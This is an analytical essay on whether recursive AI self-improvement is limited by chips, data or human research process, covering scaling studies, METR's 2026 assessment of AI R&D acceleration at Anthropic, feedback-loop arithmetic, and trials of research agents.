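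The first version of the paper gives a total gain of 21,400 over the LSTM at about 2×10^23 FLOP, based on extrapolating both changes to that scale and including the smaller ones. The largest training runs today are far bigger than that. The revision gives a total only for 2023, when runs were smaller, and lowers it from 6,930 to 3,360. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, which leaves about 2.6 for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, these two changes account for 88% of the total.

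### What would happen on a fixed stock of chips

Both changes are scale-dependent improvements that labs have known about since 2022. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress since then came from old ideas working better in larger runs, and a lab that couldn't enlarge its runs would have missed that progress.

In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), J. Tillman uses the first version's figures to calculate how much efficiency would have improved from 2017 to 2025 if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The gain would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of that gain would have come from the switch to Transformers, so a lab that already had them in 2017 would have seen very little improvement.

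Estimates of software progress depend on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that trains the same kind of modern Transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Anyone who uses the 63% figure to forecast a software intelligence explosion is assuming gains that the lab can't get without more chips.

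Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in an appendix. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the training compute and C the model's capability, with

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further doesn't help. Even if AI researchers invented algorithms a thousand times better, they would have to wait for chips to use them.

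They also offer the good reply that labs may have found ideas that work at large scale because scaling up gave them a reason to look for such ideas. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would look for ideas that make better use of the runs it can do, as university groups already do to some extent. We can't learn from history how many of these ideas exist, because the leading labs haven't had to depend on them.

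Tillman thinks scale-dependence could even make an explosion more likely, because each increase in compute may open up new ideas that smaller runs couldn't use, and a lab with much larger runs could have a richer pool of ideas than past labs had. That is possible, but the only evidence for it is general reasoning about what larger systems can do.

Finding a scale-dependent improvement may also take far less compute than using it. The Transformer's steeper slope showed up in three days on eight chips. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found another such improvement by adding layers to a Transformer partway through training. A standard Transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match the grown model at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times as much at 1.2×10^21, and the team projects 2.7 times at 10^25. This supports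 the claim that a design change can alter the slope, which many researchers had doubted. But the projected advantage less than doubles while compute grows 100,000-fold, so a lab with fixed chips would lose much less by training only at small scale than it would have with the Transformer.

### How much the extrapolation can bear

Gundlach and colleagues trained nothing larger than about 10^18 FLOP, and their LSTMs stayed below 10^17. Their totals for 10^23 therefore extend the fitted lines by a factor of at least 100,000, over which small errors in slope grow very large. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't hold that loss fixed, the range was 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every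 case, so the split between old and new ideas is more reliable than the total.

The LSTM may also have been poorly tuned. Few people have studied how to train LSTMs at scale, whereas researchers spent years working this out for Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the experiment may understate the Transformers' lead, because all the models read passages of only 128 tokens and earlier work found that Transformers do better partly by using long passages. Gundlach and colleagues also assumed a constant gain of only 2 from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, but Tillman cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20, both growing with compute.

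Evidence from full-sized models supports the same conclusion at the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions. (Thompson also co-wrote the Gundlach paper.) They attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to training compute. The compute behind the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while software improvements shared across the field contributed a factor of 7.5. But their method assumes that an improvement helps equally at every scale, so it can't separate the effect of a larger run from that of an old idea that helps more in a larger run.

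Below the frontier, Mertens and colleagues found that the compute a major developer needed for an exam score of 15% fell 50-fold in about two years. That doesn't fit the picture of slow progress in smaller runs. The difference may be due to what the two papers measured, since Gundlach and colleagues tested how well models predict ordinary web text, while Mertens and colleagues used exam scores. Training data that resembles exam questions can raise exam scores without making models much better at predicting web text.

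### The case that the progress was in the data

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture and training method as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but performs far better. Millidge attributed the difference almost entirely to data. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, aimed at the skills that people test. Millidge offered this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence, and proposed settling the question by training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

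In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared the gains from newer training recipes with those from newer data. They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, newer data improved results as much as 12 times more compute would have, and newer recipes as much as 3.7 times more.

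Patel and Han also report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with about 44-fold if the two gains were independent. Once a lab had the 2025 data, the 2025 recipe apparently added little at this size. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but that doesn't mean the savings in compute multiply.

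The experiment probably favours data over changes to the recipe. Many of those changes are meant to keep very large runs stable and do nothing at 10^19 FLOP. Small models also benefit more from careful filtering, because they have less room to store junk. Tillman cites a paper which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. So Millidge's claim holds up for small training runs on web text, but remains open for the largest ones. The study also left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. Reinforcement learning produced much of the progress since 2024.

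The data explanation is more encouraging than the scale explanation for a loop on fixed hardware, because better data can improve a model without a larger training run. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many data improvements by training on each version and comparing the results. But most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same store of web pages, and a lab can pick out the best pages only once. Cunningham and colleagues regard filtering web text as a one-off gain, but think the tasks and examples used after the main training may be easier to keep supplying, with AI systems helping to design them.

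### Data as the scarce input

If most progress came from data, a shortage of data could stop AI self-improvement even in a lab with plenty of chips and good algorithms. The AI news site Transformer makes this case in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Labs now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice tasks for several of them, told the site that human experts are the main constraint. For example, building tasks that teach a model to resist malicious instructions requires people who are very good at attacking models, and few such people are available to hire.

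Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that this applies to AI research too, because designing experiments and running huge clusters depend on knowledge that people have never written down. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, labs would need months of recordings, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail.

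Tom Davidson answers that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI needs, so a far more efficient way of learning must exist, and automated researchers could find it quickly. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about 20 hours. This shows that such a method is possible, but not how many experiments it would take to find. Data for AI research is also easier to make than most, since a program can check whether code runs faster or a model's loss falls. Judgement about large training runs is harder to teach this way, because the missing data Reed describes includes the results of studies that nobody has run, and running them takes compute.

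There is also a statistical argument that data won't be the limit. In a 2024 analysis, Ho and colleagues attributed most efficiency gains to models learning more from the same amount of data. Ho now calls this weak evidence because small changes to the calculation sometimes reversed the result.

### How fast software improves each year

Ho collected the published estimates of the yearly rate in a review for Epoch AI in February 2026. They include estimates from the 2024 study, a 2025 study by Ho and other colleagues, a study by Aaron Scher, and a study by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. The table also includes the two experimental results, with the revised total of 3,360 from Gundlach and colleagues spread over eleven years.

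| Source | Fall in compute needed, per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | about 2.1 times | none |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's judgement, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

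Reviews of this literature also give different rates of software progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of two to six per year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives a factor of three to sixty.

The low figures come from controlled experiments on small models, and these experiments leave out training after the main run. Most of the higher ones come from comparing released models, where researchers often have to guess the training compute. In one such comparison, GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released about a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, it would give an absurd 240-million-fold improvement. Whitfill also points out that labs with more compute tend to have better software, which can bias the statistics in either direction. Ho accepts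 that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 study found.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better software has cut the price of reaching a fixed score with openly available models by about a factor of three each year, after allowing for cheaper chips. That rate is close to the 2024 figure for training, although it concerns the cost of running models.

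Ho's figure of tenfold a year is a personal judgement that tries to include training after the main run, much of which most estimates miss. Such training gave early reasoning models, which learn to think at length before they answer, about as large a gain on some tests as ten times the training compute would have. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could produce a tenfold yearly rate, because over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 it would mean a millionfold gain between two fairly similar designs. Ho thinks that better data and scale-dependence both contributed a lot, but that neither clearly explains all of it.

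The assumed growth rate of software efficiency can change whether the feedback loop appears self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues assumed threefold growth a year and calculated that acceleration sustains itself if each point of capability raises research productivity by at least 15%. With tenfold growth and the rest of the calculation unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%. They estimate the actual figure at 9%, which would mean the loop is already sustaining itself. With 1.5-fold growth, the rate they take from Gundlach and colleagues for small runs, the threshold rises to about 42%. A forecast that holds chips fixed should exclude whatever part of the growth came from larger runs, but nobody knows how large that part is.

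Ho weighs the faster rate against the dependence on scale, considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, and expects compute to be a strong constraint. Ho still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year at about 15%, which is within Davidson's range of 10–40% for an explosion of that size.

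## Anthropic in 2026: faster progress without faster growth in training compute

In 2026 Anthropic let METR see internal figures that outsiders don't have when they estimate software progress. METR staff worked with these figures from 12 August to 29 October, and on 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up came from using AI in the research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

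### How METR measured the pace

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, training compute by area, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

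The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Part of this result comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of about 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and the newer models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

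METR's overall judgement is less precise than the index. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3, and the people who worked on the project disagreed among themselves. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, which may make progress look faster than it is. Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 20% higher, for example, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The estimate could also be too low, as METR notes that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and that the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became.

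METR applies its conclusion only to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters less for self-improvement than for the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, from the broad ones that most jobs need. A feedback loop in AI research can run on the narrow ones alone. But a lab also has to choose which experiments to run, and that choice is harder to check than code.

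The share of the speed-up due to AI is harder to establish. METR put it at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This is an expert judgement, because no one can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Taken literally, it means AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, possibly including the new kind of training behind reasoning models. In April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and reasoning models seemed to be driving it. A discovery like that can speed up progress for a while, whoever makes it.

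### Training compute was still growing

A lab that enlarges its training runs at a steady rate should make steady progress. To double that pace through larger runs alone, it would have to make them grow much faster. In the data Cunningham and colleagues use, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. Training runs that grow 4.5-fold a year therefore add about 10 points a year, and software that becomes three times as efficient each year adds about 7, for a total of about 17.

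At 1.9 times that pace, the index rises by about 32 points. If software still added only 7, training runs would have to grow almost fiftyfold in a year to supply the other 25. METR had the company's records of training compute and would almost certainly have noticed such a change. If training runs kept adding 10 points, software had to add 22, about three times as many as before. Anthropic's own growth rates may differ from these industry averages, but doubling the overall pace without faster growth in training compute would still mean more than doubling the software part.

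Compute still matters, because larger training runs supply almost a third of the progress in the example. METR's statement also covers only training compute, but experiments and the AI agents that help with the research use chips too. If Anthropic shifted research compute to coding agents as sharply as OpenAI did, part of what METR counts as AI's contribution also came from chips.

When an improvement's benefit depends on the scale of compute, gains from more chips can also be mistaken for gains from software. But that was equally true before October 2025, so it does not easily explain why the pace changed.

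The assessment counts against the strictest version of the hardware view. One of Whitfill and Wu's two regressions implied that extra research effort achieves nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments rises with it. If that were right, AI assistance could have sped up Anthropic's software progress only if the company had also become able to run many more such experiments, or had learned to get the same information from smaller ones. Either is possible, but a milder limit, under which extra research effort helps with diminishing returns, fits METR's result without assuming either.

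### The next 12 months, and what Anthropic removed

METR also looked for limits that might slow Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It therefore concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

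The finding also assumes that Anthropic keeps buying chips. A lab can expect to have enough compute for experiments over the coming year because it has ordered more chips. That expectation is weak evidence of how much progress the same lab would make with a fixed stock of chips.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the removed material included the analysis of possible limits. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together.

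Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat printed in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but did not want to publish exactly what was driving the speed-up, because the information is commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to achieve it. That is a reasonable motive for a company that has asked the industry to slow down. But because of the redactions, the public version gives much better evidence for the size of the speed-up than for its causes, which readers would need to know to judge whether chips or software mattered more.

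McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress "in the coming weeks". Anthropic's earlier publications give some reason to read that analysis with caution. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

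### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect than the index shows. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls on Slack and in interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the figure staff had given a few months earlier for the model Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. For example, if an engineer now finishes twelve analyses in the time one used to take, eleven of them may not have been worth doing before.

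In May 2026 METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Controlled trials are no longer a simple alternative. In data from the first half of 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. When it began a larger trial that August, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The trial therefore lacked the people most likely to benefit from AI and probably understated its effect.

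Others used their own judgement to correct the surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discussed an earlier poll whose average answer was a fourfold gain. Its author guessed that the effect was equivalent to all staff working about 1.55 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, estimated that engineering had sped up by a factor of 1.6, but AI progress as a whole by only about 1.15. Such discounts were sensible, but some forecasts based on them proved too low. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

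The twelvefold answer and the doubled pace could both be roughly right. In the CES formula with equal weights and fixed compute, twelve times the research effort speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.6 at ρ = −0.4 and 3.5 at ρ = 0. The index figures above imply a factor of about 3. We can't use this comparison to estimate ρ, because the twelvefold figure is too unreliable and Anthropic's compute was not fixed.

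Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer the effect from what staff produce rather than what they report. Anthropic had disclosed that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have risen eightfold. But Kwa argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that a researcher's total output more than doubled.

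A researcher who used to spend half the day coding illustrates the argument. If code and other work combine as in the Cobb–Douglas formula, the researcher still spends half the day coding, produces eight times as much code, and gets √8, or about 2.8, times as much research done. If research instead needs code and other work in fixed proportions, the researcher could only double both even if coding took no time, so nobody would write eight times as much code unless most of it was useless. The reported eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that extra code has some value even when the rest of the work does not keep up.

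The assumption about the code is the weak point. Agents may write longer programs than people do, or programs that nobody would have paid a person to write. A reader of Kwa's post on the forum LessWrong objected that easier coding may let a company test more ideas while it finds good ones about as often as before. The result also depends on how much of the job was coding. If it was a quarter instead of half, the Cobb–Douglas gain is 1.7. Kwa describes the conclusion as a personal opinion and says others at METR disagree with it.

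### When the loop would sustain itself

A lab can speed up its research with AI without starting a process that keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues derived a test for the difference. They begin with an equation of the kind that Whitfill and Wu used, in which the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to

$$A^{\phi}R^{\lambda}$$

where R is research effort, including that of AI. Now raise A by 1% and leave staff numbers and chips as they are. The rate changes directly by φ%, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. It also changes indirectly. Better algorithms raise the models' capability, more capable models raise research effort, and more research effort produces improvements faster. Let c be the response of capability to efficiency and s the response of research effort to capability. The indirect effect is then λ × s × c per cent.

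Progress accelerates if the rate of improvement rises by more than 1% when A rises by 1%, since the percentage growth of A is then going up. The condition is φ + λsc > 1, which rearranges to

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\times s\times c>1$$

The first factor, the return to research, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when software progress is steady. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because the two rates had been about equal. They set c to 6.5 because the index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.72-fold (an increase of 1 in its natural logarithm). The remaining factor, s, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more index point. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

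Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. Their estimate of s, 9% per point, relies almost entirely on the poll's fourfold figure for staff productivity. The true value could well be lower, since a gain in staff productivity affects only the part of research that depends on labour. It could also be higher, because 9% is an average over 16 index points and the latest points may have been worth more than the first.

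A value of 9% makes the product of the three factors about 0.6. Such a loop fades out if the outside inputs stop growing, but it amplifies their effect while they grow. Suppose more chips and staff alone would add 10 index points a year. The better models speed up research enough to add 6 more, those 6 lead to another 3.6, and so on, until the total approaches 25. In general, a product of p eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − p), which is 2.5 when p = 0.6.

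METR's result allows the same calculation in reverse, using measured progress instead of a poll. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace corresponds to a product of 0.47, and the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to 0.33 to 0.64. If only 80% of the speed-up came from AI, the central figure falls to about 0.42. Both central figures broadly agree with the earlier estimate and imply that the loop has somewhat less than half the strength it would need.

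This calculation could never give a product above 1, because it assumes that the pace has settled at a new level, which happens only when the loop is below the threshold. In a self-sustaining loop, the pace would keep rising while chips and staff grew at their usual rates. A single average for the whole year cannot distinguish the two cases. For this question, METR's remark that some growth rates have recently risen further may matter more than the 1.9, though a burst of spending on experiments or agents could produce the same pattern.

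### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and technology forecaster, expects very fast AI progress but no runaway explosion. In a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the shortfall is less than a factor of two.

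Part of Naam's case is that AI does much worse in real research than on tests. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a rise of five index points goes with a doubling in the length of the tasks a model can complete. This implies that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 4 and 11 hours, respectively. For research tasks inside OpenAI, the length at which models succeed 80% of the time was about 15 minutes in July. Naam admits that the tasks differ but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Naam also cites an Anthropic graph in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none entirely by itself.

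This is good evidence that AI cannot yet run a lab. It is weaker evidence about the self-improvement loop, because a model that fails on every long task can still speed up research by saving experts hours on short ones. Anthropic staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance, and that fully autonomous work had played a small part so far.

METR's measurement is also hard to reconcile with such a weak loop. If Naam's 5 to 10 refers to the same product of three factors, the product is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would raise the pace by only 11–25%. Other causes would then have to supply more than two thirds of the speed-up to reach 1.9, but METR attributes most of it to AI. Naam's estimate could still be right if METR has misjudged the causes, which is difficult to rule out because of the redactions.

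The economist Noah Smith, who runs the blog, is agnostic. He notes that Naam's case rests on many assumptions and doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, since AI may soon outdo people at most things even without an intelligence explosion.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, offers a more optimistic calculation, though not in reply to Naam. Tadepalli separates two things that the test above combines. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will slow the research as a whole. It also has to do more work per chip, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread too thinly across the tasks it can do. For each, Tadepalli estimates how many doublings result from one doubling of cumulative research effort. Acceleration sustains itself only if both numbers exceed 1.

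The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that draw from these uncertainties, the loop sustains itself 49% of the time. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, so the result depends mostly on the disputed yearly rate of software progress. The loop never sustains itself in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it does in 85% of the fastest fifth.

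Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training. The 49% is therefore better read as the chance that the loop works if such shortages don't limit it. Naam's and Tadepalli's numbers are both based on public data but differ by a factor of at least five, which suggests that the public data can settle little.

### The slower loop through money

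All these tests take the supply of chips as given. But better AI models also earn more revenue, which the lab can spend on chips to train still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model, where revenue can pay for bigger training runs, more experiments, more AI agents or more data. These effects add to those of the software loop, so the test becomes whether the sum across all the loops exceeds 1.

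A software loop of 0.6 would therefore need only 0.4 from the other loops. With c at 6.5 and chip prices unchanged, bigger training runs supply that much if each index point raises the lab's training budget by about 6%. According to Cunningham and colleagues, revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, which is almost 7% per point at the older pace of 17 points a year. By this arithmetic, the loops together might already be strong enough. But much of that growth came from customers discovering what existing models could do, and investors, not customers, have paid for most of the labs' spending.

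Revenue growth has also sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing at that rate once it accounts for most of the total.

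Increased spending takes longer to have an effect than software improvements do, because new chips need factories, data centres and power supplies. One company can outbid others for chips without raising the price much, but the industry as a whole cannot. The world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Local opposition causes further delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026. In the long run, spending on AI cannot keep growing faster than the economy.

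Part of this loop is already in the historical trend, because revenue and investment allowed training runs to grow four- to fivefold a year. To accelerate progress, the loop would have to make training runs grow faster than that. Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year, yet METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's speed-up. So as of October 2026, the extra money's main effect on the pace of progress had not come through larger training runs.

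## Where research agents fail although compute is available

Anthropic doubled its pace without faster growth in its training runs, which suggests that much of what had slowed it down was human work. On the process view, such work is the main limit on AI research everywhere. Someone has to choose the question, find the bugs, interpret the results, check what colleagues and agents have produced, and persuade a large organisation to act on it. People who hold this view accept that experiments need chips, but they claim that a lab with its present staff and agents would gain little from twice as many chips, because it couldn't think of enough good experiments to use them or keep up with the results.

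### Lambert's case for friction

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models now help to build their successors. But he expects friction to reduce the gains so much that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but Lambert thinks this covers too little of the job, because a lab has to improve many things at once without making any of them worse. In post-training, the training that follows the main run, Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1–3% of performance. Lambert also recalls that AutoML, software that searched automatically for better network designs, caused excitement between 2017 and 2022 but never changed how Lambert worked. AutoML is a weak precedent for agents, since it couldn't read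 papers or debug a failed run.

The people who direct the agents also limit how much the agents accomplish. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas, so the hundredth copy contributes less than the tenth. If so, running a hundred times as many agents raises L, the research effort in the CES formula, by much less than a hundredfold. Lambert expects AI models that direct other agents to run into the same problem.

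Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that further progress gets harder as scientists understand more about intelligence. Whitfill and Wu's equation expresses the same idea when φ is below 1. This brake would slow a lab whichever input was scarce, so it doesn't favour the process view over the hardware view.

Lambert describes the final bottleneck as "the intuition of the best few researchers (and time to run experiments)". Chips still matter on this account because a lab with more of them can run more experiments at once.

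### Two unpublished questions for Claude Opus 4.8

If the process view is right, agents should fail at research even when they have more compute than they can use. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished study, and the researchers who had done the study graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. In this method, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer and the graders have spent months on the question. Ordinary peer review is less dependable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

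One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control each one by adjusting the numbers inside the model. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate because new data differ from the old. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a 24-hour extension. It had $3,000 of API credit for its own thinking and a separate budget of GPU time for experiments. The authors had helped set budgets that they thought were sufficient for the question.

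The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the agent in charge traced the crashes to a missing directory. But the papers they wrote were poor. On a scale of 1 to 6, the study rated the personality paper 2 and the detector paper 1, both clear rejections.

Both agents began with ideas much like the authors' own early ones, tested them on small data sets that were often artificial or hand-picked, and gave them up too easily. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches on its first day, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the requested kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

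A second AI agent reviewed each draft, pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and never recommended acceptance. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

### What the unspent budget shows

The personality agent spent just over a third of its API credit, and the detector agent spent about 40%. One of the agents declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. The detector agent last changed its basic approach with about 110 of the original 120 hours remaining. It used most of that time on further checks and ten rounds of revising the same negative result.

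The doubling test shows unusually clearly that compute was not the limit here. Twice the API credit would not have helped, because the agents didn't use up the credit they had. They also had compute left over for experiments. The graders objected to the choice of experiments and the reasoning, not the number of experiments, so the limit was the agents' judgement.

That finding applies to two questions that needed fairly little compute, and neither called for a near-frontier experiment. The authors' own studies used far more GPU time.

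GPT-5.6 Sol also managed its budget badly in a rerun of the detector question, but it ran out of money, whereas Opus 4.8 left some unspent. The team used the model's "ultra" setting, which OpenAI says runs four agents in parallel by default. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out different ideas, and the agent began to scale one up only when little remained. More credit might have helped this agent, but so would better planning.

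Compute also affected the quality of the work. In pilot runs with reasoning turned off, the papers were so weak that the team didn't send them to the authors. Reasoning uses inference compute, so a lab can get some of what looks like judgement by adding chips. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively expect further gains from more reasoning, but not from more time.

A sample of two can't show how often agents would succeed. An agent able to answer 30% of such questions would fail on both about half the time. Before the experiment, the project's collaborators also gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a weak acceptance or better. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. According to the project's own paper, some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Such biases could turn a borderline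 acceptance into a rejection, but they are less likely to explain scores of 1 and 2 for papers that the agents' own reviewer had also rejected.

The model's age is a bigger problem for anyone using the result today. Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's strongest model even in August, but the team couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. People are also bad at predicting which parts of research an agent will fail at. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't fix, but the agents fixed every error except a bug in the software that ran them.

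It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions like these. Much of it may come from improving scores on a known measure, which agents have already done on small models through automated search.

### What agents complete at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often agents complete the everyday work that the company's researchers give them. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

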